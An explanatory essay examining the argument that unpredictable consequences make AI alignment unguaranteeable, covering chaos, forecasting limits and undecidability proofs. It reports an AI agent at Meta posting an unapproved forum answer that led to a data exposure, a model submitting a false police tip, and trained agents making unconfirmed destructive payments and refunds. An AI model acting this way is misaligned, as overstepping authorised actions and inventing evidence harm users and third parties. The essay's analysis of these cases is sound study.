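# Unpredictable consequences, AI alignment and the case for restricting AI capabilities

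## The argument from unpredictable consequences, and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. Most researchers in the field treat it as a problem that enough work could solve. Some writers disagree. One of their arguments, parts of which are older than AI, is that nobody, including the AI, can predict where its actions will lead once people and other systems react to them. An AI could therefore do great damage while trying to help, so these writers argue for limiting what AI systems can do.

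### An incident at Meta

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house AI system to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The system also posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data that they had no permission to see.

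The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though a spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". The spokesperson also said that the AI had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by checking it first.

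So an ordinary request led to a security breach, and a person took the last step. The case is an imperfect example because the answer was inaccurate and nobody had approved it. Someone could reasonably reply that a more accurate and better-behaved system would have caused no trouble. Proponents of the argument from unpredictable consequences make the stronger claim that such chains of events would still occur even if the AI got its facts right and followed its instructions.

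### The terms

The Meta system was an *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. Its tool let it post on a forum. The public post was a *side effect*, a change to the world that an action causes but the task did not call for. The data exposure was a *downstream consequence*, an effect that an action causes through one or more later events, such as the reactions of other people or systems.

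To foresee the exposure, the agent would have needed a good *world model*, an internal or explicit representation of how its surroundings respond to actions. That model would have had to cover both the forum software and a colleague who was ready to act on an unchecked answer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives an example in which even an excellent world model falls short. An AI helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how two proteins bind, and the work is harmless according to everything known at the time. Later, a pathogen that did not exist when the AI acted emerges and relies on a closely related interaction, so the same knowledge becomes useful for causing harm.

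A system's *capability* is what it can do, know or reach, whether or not anyone wants it to. A *capability restriction* is any deliberate limit on a system's capability, or on how capable systems are allowed to become. Read-only access to the forum would have been a small restriction. It would have stopped the agent from posting, but the engineer could still have copied the wrong answer to the forum by hand.

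"Alignment" is the most troublesome word of the set. Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected more than thirty published statements of the alignment problem and its close relatives, and they do not all describe the same thing. One asks that AI systems "try to do the right thing". Another asks for "an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it". These are different demands, and they need different names:

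- *Intent alignment*: the system is trying to do what the people it acts for want, judged by what could be known when it acted.
- *Outcome alignment*: the system's actions in fact have good results, judged by what happens afterwards.

A system can be intent-aligned and still produce a bad outcome. Suppose that an action *a* leads to the outcome *f(a)*, that the system's world model predicts the outcome *g(a)*, and that the system and its user assign the same value *U* to every outcome. The system then picks the action with the highest *U(g(a))*, which is a strong form of intent alignment. But the user gets *U(f(a))*, which can be very low if *g* mispredicts the outcomes of certain actions, even though the system and the user agree perfectly about values.

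Großmann argues for keeping the two senses apart, partly because a judgement based on results can always change later. If an AI had invented the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, its action would have looked aligned by any standard then available. If Transformers then caused severe harm decades later, a test based on consequences would reclassify that AI as misaligned. Courts avoid this problem in negligence law by considering what a person could have known at the time. Großmann also points out that intent is ambiguous. It can mean the literal instruction, the wider goal, the result a user expected, or one the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody fixes the meaning beforehand, people can later describe almost any bad result as "unintended".

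Alignment with intent and alignment with outcomes can fail separately. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, had the task of inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. In doing so, it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives. Presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted the police to receive invented evidence, so the behaviour was bad by the standard of intent. It did little damage by the standard of outcomes, because a filter unrelated to the model stopped the tip.

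### The argument in six steps

Different writers contribute different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody, the system included, can foresee the effects of a capable system's actions beyond a short horizon.
2. Nobody can foresee or check in advance what the system itself will do.
3. Alignment requires such foresight.
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee alignment.
5. The harm that a system could do grows with its capability.
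6. Therefore people should restrict the capabilities of AI systems.

Premise 1 is about the world, and premise 2 is about the machine. In the Meta incident, premise 1 applies to the employee who acted on the agent's unapproved post, and premise 2 applies to the post itself. Neither premise implies the other. Even if the engineer had been able to read every step of the agent's plan in advance, the employee's reaction would still have been hard to predict. Conversely, opponents of a strong chess program cannot predict its next move, but that move affects only the game.

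The "short horizon" in premise 1 is a *prediction horizon*, the time or number of steps after which a forecast is no better than a guess from general averages. This horizon may differ from subject to subject, so premise 1 may be true for some subjects and false for others.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. As a claim about outcome alignment, the premise is close to true by definition, since nobody can be sure of good results without knowing the results. But it is far from obvious if it is about intent alignment, and its critics dispute it on this ground. For example, a surgeon who follows the best available evidence has not betrayed a patient who then reacts badly to the anaesthetic. An author who defends premise 3 as a claim about outcomes, and then concludes that no AI can be trusted even to try to help, has switched from outcome alignment to intent alignment.

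The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 6, which premise 5 only partly fills. Yampolskiy writes that the impact of AI, "both positive and negative", is strongly correlated with its capability. If so, restricting capabilities gives up benefits along with dangers. To reach step 6, the argument must also assume that, above some level of possible harm, people should not build a system whose safety they cannot guarantee. Yampolskiy accepts this assumption, at least for threats to human existence, where he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety", but others in the same tradition do not accept it. Step 6 also leaves open which capabilities to restrict, and the proposals that AI companies and legislators made in late 2026 are only one kind of answer.

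### Impossible, intractable, or without a guarantee

Step 4 is that nobody can *guarantee* alignment. People who repeat the argument often state this conclusion more strongly, and it has three versions that differ in strength.

In the strongest version of the argument, alignment is *impossible*, meaning that no method could achieve it. This claim needs a proof from stated assumptions. Computer scientists have proved that some types of question about programs are *undecidable*, which means that no single procedure answers every case correctly, though many individual cases may still be easy.

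On the middle version, alignment is *intractable*. In computer science, a problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but solving it would in the worst case take more time, computation or data than anyone could have. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is often just "hopeless".

The weakest version of the claim is that alignment comes *without a guarantee*. A guarantee is an assurance that holds in every case within a stated range. Developers may have good evidence that failure is rare even without one.

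Checkers shows how switching between these versions misleads. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered a player who chooses each move by working out the opponent's best reply, the best reply to that, and so on. He wrote that such a player has taken on "an impossible task". In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their proof examined only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The task was intractable with the machines and methods of 1960 but not impossible, and anyone who took Wiener's word literally would have wrongly concluded that nobody could ever know the result.

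Inferring the strongest version from the weakest would have misled people even sooner. In 1960, nobody could look ahead to the end of a checkers game, and no checkers program was guaranteed to play well. Yet by Wiener's own account, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, programs that learned from experience could beat the people who had written them. The inability to look ahead did not mean that nobody could build a machine that played well.

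The difference matters a great deal for AI policy. If alignment is impossible, waiting for better research is pointless, and any restriction justified on that basis has to be permanent. If alignment is intractable in the worst case, designers can try to avoid that case by building narrower systems that people can check. If alignment is possible but can't be guaranteed, the case for restriction depends on how often failures happen and how bad they are, and restriction has to be weighed against testing, monitoring and repair.

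The weakest version is still serious. Großmann stresses that a tiny failure rate can produce many failures in a system that people use millions of times. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is about 63% over a million uses and over 99% over five million. This matters a great deal when nobody can undo the failure, though it hardly matters when the failure is a wrong answer about a recipe.

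### Where the argument comes from

The first premise began in sociology. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate acts so often have effects that nobody planned. His reasons included incomplete knowledge, error, and a concern with immediate results that crowds out thought about later ones. He added that a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts, and he warned against assuming that unforeseen effects must be bad. Merton made the weakest kind of claim, that foresight often fails for reasons one can study. His subject was human action, and governments and companies also act beyond their prediction horizons, so anyone who uses the first premise against AI in particular has to explain what makes AI different.

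Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that machines work so fast that this understanding would come too late, after the machine had finished its task. Being able to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who does not know when to do it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He therefore advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that the goal built into it is "the purpose which we really desire". This supports premise 2 in its weakest form, and apart from the loose remark about checkers, Wiener makes no claim of impossibility.

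Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds the strongest version. He borrows a distinction between two uses of "impossible", a mathematical proof from given axioms and "I can't see any way to do that", and says he is after the first. He concludes that the problem of controlling AI "is not solvable", but in the same sentence he explains that people can have safer AI but never AI that is 100% safe. This means only that safety can't be guaranteed. In the next paragraph he writes that nobody yet knows the status of the problem with any confidence. His argument also concerns the hardest case, a *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) that keeps improving itself, and he grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He therefore claims the strongest version, but the passages that state his conclusion support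 a weaker one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known formulation of the argument. Yudkowsky argues that the outputs of an AGI, an AI with general abilities at or above the human level, produce their results by way of the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand. People therefore cannot tell from inspecting the outputs whether the results will be good. AI is different here because it finds options people would never have considered. He adds that an AI whose plans humans could fully check in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in the field concerned. If that is right, the problem described in premise 2 gets worse as capability grows.

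Yudkowsky explicitly denies that the essay is a proof of impossibility, though many readers take it for one. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they are not on course to solve it in time, on a first attempt that must not fail. He does not ask for a guarantee, and says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. His position is a forecast about what people will manage in practice, so none of the three strengths quite fits it. He is also doubtful about modest restrictions. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one does not stop a less careful company from building something dangerous a few months later.

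Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, published the most recent statement of the argument in November 2026. He writes in one heading that alignment "is not solvable", but in the text below it he allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can give general guarantees for systems operating in an open-ended world. He therefore holds the weakest of the three versions, although the heading suggests the strongest. He also shifts the problem from the single machine to the society around it, where systems that each behave acceptably can still do harm together. The remedy he recommends is mostly for institutions to monitor what AI does after its release, hold the people who deploy it accountable, and repeatedly decide which uses need restricting, rather than to cap its capabilities.

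## How far ahead the effects of an action can be predicted

Premise 1 of the argument is that nobody can foresee the effects of a capable system's actions beyond a short horizon. How far ahead anyone can predict depends on the subject. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead, but meteorologists can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring. The horizon also depends on whether the forecast is limited by small errors that grow, by a calculation that takes as long as the events themselves, or by a lack of information that nobody has yet. Better instruments, faster computers and smarter AI help much more with some of these limits than with others.

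### Chaos and the horizon formula

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures that state with an error *e₀*, the error after a time *t* is roughly *e₀* × exp(*λt*). Mathematicians call the average growth rate *λ* the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some tolerance, and solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

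*T* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(tolerance / *e₀*)

The logistic map is a standard example. It turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into *rx*(1 − *x*), and ecologists use it as a toy model of a population that grows while it is small and crashes when it gets crowded. At *r* = 4, *λ* equals ln 2, so an error doubles with every step on average. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ has to grow a billionfold to reach 0.1, which takes about 30 steps because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Doubling the horizon to 60 steps would require a measurement a billion times more precise.

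This is the best mathematical support for premise 1. Better sensors and analysis mostly reduce the initial error, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of that error, so even huge reductions extend it only a little. The formula applies to every forecaster, including an AI that intends harm. But a chaotic system can still have a long horizon, because *λ* can be tiny. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, yet errors in their positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

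The formula may be too optimistic for weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what meteorologists call the "real" butterfly effect, which dates back to a 1969 paper by Edward Lorenz. Errors begin in small, fast air movements and spread to larger ones, and smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement in measurement adds less forecast time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second added two, the third added one, and so on, all possible improvements together would never add more than eight days. On this view, even near-perfect measurements leave a finite limit on forecasts, traditionally put at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a calculation that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful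 forecasts for the middle latitudes only to about 15 days.

Premise 1 is about the effects of actions, and an action's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. In a chaotic system, that difference grows just as a measurement error does. Opening a window today may change which days it rains two months from now without making rain more likely. Beyond the prediction horizon, an action can change almost every detail but leave the averages the same, so showing that its effects can't be predicted in detail isn't enough to show that it is dangerous.

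### Computational irreducibility

Chaos is a problem for forecasters who don't know the starting state exactly. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram described a limit that would remain even if they did. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding its result takes at least as much work as going through its steps.

Wolfram's favourite example of irreducibility is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts from a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and a fixed rule produces each new row from the row above. A cell turns black if exactly one of these conditions held in the row above: its left neighbour was black, and either the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. Nothing about the system is hidden or uncertain, yet the colours in the middle column look random, and Wolfram knew of no way to find the colour in the millionth row except by working through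 the rows before it. He suspected that there is no shortcut, but this was still a conjecture in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling it.

The logistic map shows that a system can be chaotic without being computationally irreducible. At *r* = 4 the map is chaotic, but its value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √*x₀*), so anyone who knew the starting value *x₀* exactly could calculate the millionth value without calculating the ones before it. However, the factor 2ⁿ magnifies any error in *x₀*, so the formula can't predict that far ahead from a measured starting value.

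Faster computers help more against irreducibility than against chaos. A simulation that runs a hundred times faster than the process it copies will show the result before the process reaches it. Irreducibility also concerns the exact result, and people often want much less detail than that. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that for some irreducible patterns of this type, grouping the cells into blocks and following only the blocks can produce a simpler, predictable pattern. At least one of the patterns they simplified can carry out any computation that a computer can.

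This weakens the appeal to irreducibility in arguments about AI. Economies and societies may well be irreducible in Wolfram's sense, since nobody can work out every transaction in the next year without something like a full copy of the economy. But anyone who concludes from this that nobody can foresee serious harm must also argue that the harm depends on fine detail. Some harms do, such as one that occurs only if a particular employee reads a wrong answer on a forum. Others, such as the drop in sales caused by a large tax, can be predicted without that detail.

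### Chains of events

A third argument for premise 1 does not depend on physics. To foresee a distant consequence, a forecaster has to predict every event leading to it correctly. If the forecaster has a 95% chance of predicting each event in a chain of twenty, independently of the rest, the chance of predicting the whole chain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, the forecaster would need about a 99.5% chance of predicting each event.

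The arithmetic is correct, but people often apply it where its assumptions fail. The first assumption is that the links are independent. If all twenty predictions depend only on one condition, such as a law staying in force, and that condition has a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain also has a 95% chance of being right. If no two links ever fail together, the twenty 5% chances of failure add up to 100%, so one link always fails and the whole chain is never right. A 95% chance per link is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 95% for the chain.

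Many effects die out along the chain, but the calculation also assumes that a mistake at one link ruins everything after it. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor *a* and adds a new error of 0.01. The error reaches about 1.9 after twenty steps if *a* is 1.2, but never exceeds 0.05 if *a* is 0.8, however long the chain. Many arrangements in society keep *a* below one. For example, banks reverse mistaken payments, editors print corrections, and a spam filter stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police. However, reactions between many automated systems can push *a* above one. A forecaster can also predict an outcome correctly while being wrong about the steps that lead to it, like someone who predicts that a traveller will reach Rome by Friday and doesn't know that she will miss the first train.

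Finally, sometimes only the total matters. An insurer cannot tell which customers will crash their cars this year, but it can predict the number of crashes well enough to set its prices. A company whose AI system answers millions of questions a day can similarly estimate how many ordinary mistakes the system will make. This method does not help predict whether a single action will cause a disaster, because there is nothing to average over.

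The 36% figure does not apply to a forecaster who checks what has happened after each link and then predicts only the next event. Checking helps only if it is fast enough and the earlier steps can still be undone.

### Predicting people

How much of this matters in practice depends on how well anyone can predict what people do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a careful test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, each with a child born around 2000. The data covered the years from the child's birth to age nine, and the teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The teams saw the outcomes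 for half of the families and were scored on their predictions for families whose outcomes they had not seen.

The score was *R²*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' squared error to the squared error of guessing the average for everybody. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who has reached the prediction horizon scores 0. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their typical error was about 11% and 2.5% smaller, respectively, than the error from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables, chosen by an expert, did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams.

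Machine learning has improved a lot since the teams did their work in 2017, but their errors suggest that they were held back by missing information about some families rather than by weak methods. Their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and all of the teams predicted poorly for the same few families. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic data for privacy, and they warn that prediction may work better for other outcomes or with other data.

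The Challenge also tested something slightly different from premise 1, because the teams predicted how lives would turn out rather than what difference an action would make to them. A randomised trial can show that a tutoring programme raises grades on average even if nobody can predict any one child's grades.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues studied how online posts spread, a subject closer to the Meta incident. They collected 852 million Twitter posts with links from February 2015 and trained a model on the first three weeks to predict how often other users would share posts from the last week. The model could use only information available before each post went out. With every available feature it reached an *R²* of 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. Nearly all of that came from how widely the same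 user's earlier posts had spread. With features of the content alone, *R²* stayed below 0.05.

Martin and colleagues contrast these forecasts with what others have called "peeking", where the forecaster first watches how a post does in its early hours. Peeking works much better, because posts that are already popular tend to become more popular. It can be used by someone who can release something gradually and watch what happens, but not by someone who has to decide in advance.

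Martin and colleagues also describe an earlier Twitter study that predicted the spread of posts much more accurately on average than individually. Its model had an *R²* of only 0.34 for individual posts, but 0.98 when the researchers compared average predicted spread with average actual spread.

Evidence about how well people predict the distant future is scarcer, partly because few old predictions can be scored. Old long-range forecasts are often too vague to check, according to a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and even a precise forecast may concern a quantity that nobody measures reliably any more. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, avoided this problem by scoring forecasts that experts had made for research purposes in 1988 and 1997. The experts had given probabilities for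 events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose matters that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So knowledge of a subject can still improve forecasts up to 25 years ahead, at least on some questions. This finding is weak evidence about AI, whose effects are unlikely to be confined to slow-moving matters.

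On this evidence, premise 1 is close to true for individual lives and single posts, given the information anyone now has, but false for many averages and some slow-moving features of world politics.

### What part of the error is irreducible

Poor forecasts support premise 1 only if better ones are impossible. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the Fragile Families households to examine why the predictions failed. It divides the error into two parts. *Learning error* depends on the method and the amount of data, so better research can reduce it. *Irreducible error* depends only on the task, meaning the outcome to be predicted and the information the forecaster may use. Lundberg gave Nautilus the example of a parent who dies after the survey data end, which no method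 could predict from facts about family income.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that this kind of error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information. They attribute some of it to using the wrong model, some to measuring the outcome badly, and some to missing or badly measured inputs. The error that would remain after fixing all of these is true randomness, which they call aleatoric error. The parent's death, for example, might have been predictable from medical records, in which case it was not random. Nobody can tell when all the fixable errors are gone, so nobody can measure how much true randomness there is. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers should speak only of how predictable something is with current data and methods.

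This is a good objection to citing the Fragile Families Challenge as proof that lives are unpredictable in principle. It weakens premise 1 less, because an agent has to act on the information it has or can get in time. The parent's death may well be unpredictable from that information, even if a researcher with better records could have predicted it.

Martin and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by simulating a world about which they knew everything. In it, 8 billion posts spread through a network of 7 million accounts, and each account that received a post passed it on to each of its neighbours with a fixed probability. They then calculated how well an ideal forecaster could predict each post's spread if it knew who had started the post and exactly how contagious it was. If all posts were equally contagious, and about as contagious as real ones, this forecaster had an *R²* of 0.93.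 If contagiousness varied by 15% from post to post, *R²* fell to 0.60, because the few posts that were more contagious produced large and very variable outcomes. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge lowered *R²* further. In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the estimate of contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

In this simulation, the ideal forecaster cannot predict between 7% and 40% of the variation, depending on how much the posts differ. These numbers follow partly from the assumption that every decision to share is a weighted coin toss, whereas real people share things for reasons that someone might be able to discover. But to remove that randomness, a forecaster would have to know the state of mind of everyone in the network, which is unrealistic for a system answering a question on a forum.

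### What better predictors have gained

Proponents of premise 1 usually mean it to apply to systems much more capable than today's. Weather forecasting is a useful test of whether more capable systems can predict further ahead, because AI models have recently outperformed the best physics-based ones on many measures.

The success of AI weather models is a reason to be cautious about declaring prediction impossible. These models forecast the weather using about 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. People mistook this for a limit on all prediction from data, but the estimate assumed that the forecaster would search for a past day that closely resembled the present one. Neural networks learn general patterns instead.

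Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the training data for weather models, which omit the small, fast movements of air where errors grow fastest. The networks learn how these movements affect large-scale weather on average, without tracking them. To test this explanation, the researchers used a simplified mathematical atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on snapshots of the slow variables, taken at longer intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on everything. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller *λ* in the horizon formula. Reducing *λ* extends the horizon far more than reducing the initial error does.

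Finer detail also seems to make predictions worse in a real forecasting system. Pangu-Weather, an AI model made by Huawei, has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, and the 1-hour version only up to 2.0 days. Some of this difference may arise because the 1-hour version has to feed its output back into itself 24 times as often.

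Despite these gains, the models don't reproduce the butterfly effect, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the models are poor at predicting "gray swans", extreme events without precedent in the training data. They suspect that the missing detail may be one reason. This weakness matters more for the argument about AI than the models' average score does, because the effects that worry people most are rare and extreme.

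Vonich and Hakim have challenged the two-week limit itself. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model made by Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting conditions to improve the fit. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases that they optimised over a 32-day window, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

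If small changes to the starting conditions can do this, the large-scale weather may be much more predictable than meteorologists believed. But some of the adjustments probably compensate for faults in GraphCast rather than for errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The method also uses the future weather to find the starting conditions that predict it, and Vonich and Hakim say that nobody can yet find them in real time. The result shows that a longer horizon may exist, but it does not yet help anyone who has to choose an action.

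AI systems have also been catching up with people at forecasting human affairs. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives AI models and people the same questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best AI model. It projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since that report, so the projection looks reasonable.

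Even if AI matched or beat superforecasters, there would still be a limit to how far ahead it could predict. If an event has a probability *p* given everything that anyone could know beforehand, no forecaster can expect a Brier score lower than *p*(1 − *p*), even one who knows *p* exactly. For an event with a 30% chance, that is 0.21. ForecastBench started only in 2024, so its results provide little evidence about how AI would do on questions like Tetlock's, which take decades to resolve.

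### Agents predicting their own actions

An AI agent has to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action, which is a narrower skill than general forecasting. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that smaller models have difficulty doing this even one step ahead.

Some agents imagine the result of each possible action before choosing one. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether this helps, using a text game in which the agent looks for household objects and moves them around. The game is deterministic, and neither chaos nor chance affects its results. Three open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, made 1,590 decisions with four possible actions each. When the models were shown the true result of each action before choosing, they picked the best one 8 to 11 percentage points more often. When they read their own predictions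 instead, their accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 points.

The predictions did affect the models' choices, because swapping predictions between actions made those choices worse. But they added little to the information the models already had. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted success for 86% of impossible actions. The two larger models made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but most of the impossible actions they identified were ones they would have avoided anyway. The true results helped most when the best move was to look somewhere new, such as inside an unopened cupboard, because the agent had no way to predict what it would find there.

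Over whole games, however, imagining results raised the success rate of one model, Qwen-27B, from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as seeing the true results did. Yet when the model imagined its target in a new place and went there, the target was present only 32% of the time. Chen and Chen found that a note that only reminded the model of what it had seen earlier produced two thirds of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to have come from memory rather than foresight. They studied one simple environment, one-step predictions and fairly small models, so larger systems may well do better.

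Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to teach the skill directly. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled by its effect. Some tools only calculate or read, some make changes that the user can correct later, and some are "destructive", meaning that nobody can undo the result. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on example tasks that respected these labels. Before training, the model completed 53% of the office tasks and took 94 destructive actions in 498 tasks without asking the user first. After training, it completed 99% and asked before every destructive action in the first version they tested.

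They then moved the trained models to an online shop with tools that the models had never seen. Success still rose, from 74% to between 79% and 83%. But unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 in 547 tasks with the untrained model to 24 and 37 with the two main trained versions. Kovalenko and Redchych think that the models had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools, since the training had never shown them the labels themselves. Another version, which did see the labels and also practised with renamed tools, still made 19 unconfirmed calls.

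An agent that can read a label marking an action as destructive doesn't need to foresee every consequence to know when to stop and ask. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The label is correct whatever the recipients do next, which nobody can reliably predict.

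## What proofs about predicting and checking AI behaviour show

Premise 2 is that nobody can foresee or check in advance what a capable AI system itself will do. Several writers support it with mathematical proofs, and most of the underlying theorems are correct. But the theorems usually concern every decision a system might make, or every program anyone could write, whereas developers need to know whether one particular system will do certain harmful things.

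### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can predict everything a smarter system will do. A person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

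The proof rules out predicting every decision, but someone may still predict 999 out of 1,000, and Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. The proof also assumes that accurate prediction takes intelligence, which is doubtful. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic chess program and enough patience to work through its instructions by hand can predict all of its moves without understanding chess. If the person and the instructions together count as being as smart as the program, then the proof shows only that people can't predict such a system without help.

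Chess is also the standard example of what people can predict about a stronger player. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes a source that calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

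Chess ratings quantify the second half of this. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99.

Some predictions about a chess program don't require knowing which moves it will make or how the game will end. The part of the program that lists the available moves lists only legal ones. Anyone who has checked that part can be sure that the program will never move a bishop along a row, however well it plays.

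People on internet forums often argue that alignment gets harder with every advance because AI systems become less predictable as they become more capable. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that expected surprise grows with the difference in intelligence, supports the claim about predictability. The argument is reasonable if alignment means approving an agent's plan line by line, because cleverer plans are harder to follow. But in chess, the result of a game becomes easier to predict as the gap between the players' ratings grows. Weak systems can also be unpredictable, because nobody knows which mistake they will make next.

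However, chess moves have no side effects outside the game. Yampolskiy points out that in the real world there are endlessly many ways to reach a goal, most of which have effects nobody wants. Predicting that a capable agent will reach its goal is therefore reassuring only if we know what the goal is and that it excludes the harmful ways of reaching it. If the goal is slightly wrong, a more capable agent makes the bad outcome more certain. The forum argument would be better if it were about the difficulty of knowing an AI's goals rather than predicting its moves.

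### Undecidability

In a second group of results, the predictor can be any computer program, with no limit on how long it runs.

The results go back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist.

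Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turned this into a result about harm. They describe a program that does two things in order:

1. It runs some other program *T* on an input *I*, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, it carries out an instruction that harms people.

This combined program harms people if and only if *T* stops on *I*. A checker that could determine whether any given program will harm people could therefore determine whether any given *T* stops on *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker exists.

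The proof does not depend on harm being hard to recognise. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harm is a single labelled instruction and that people have already written perfect rules about it. The checker only has to determine whether the program will ever reach that instruction. The result therefore supports premise 2 without relying on premise 1.

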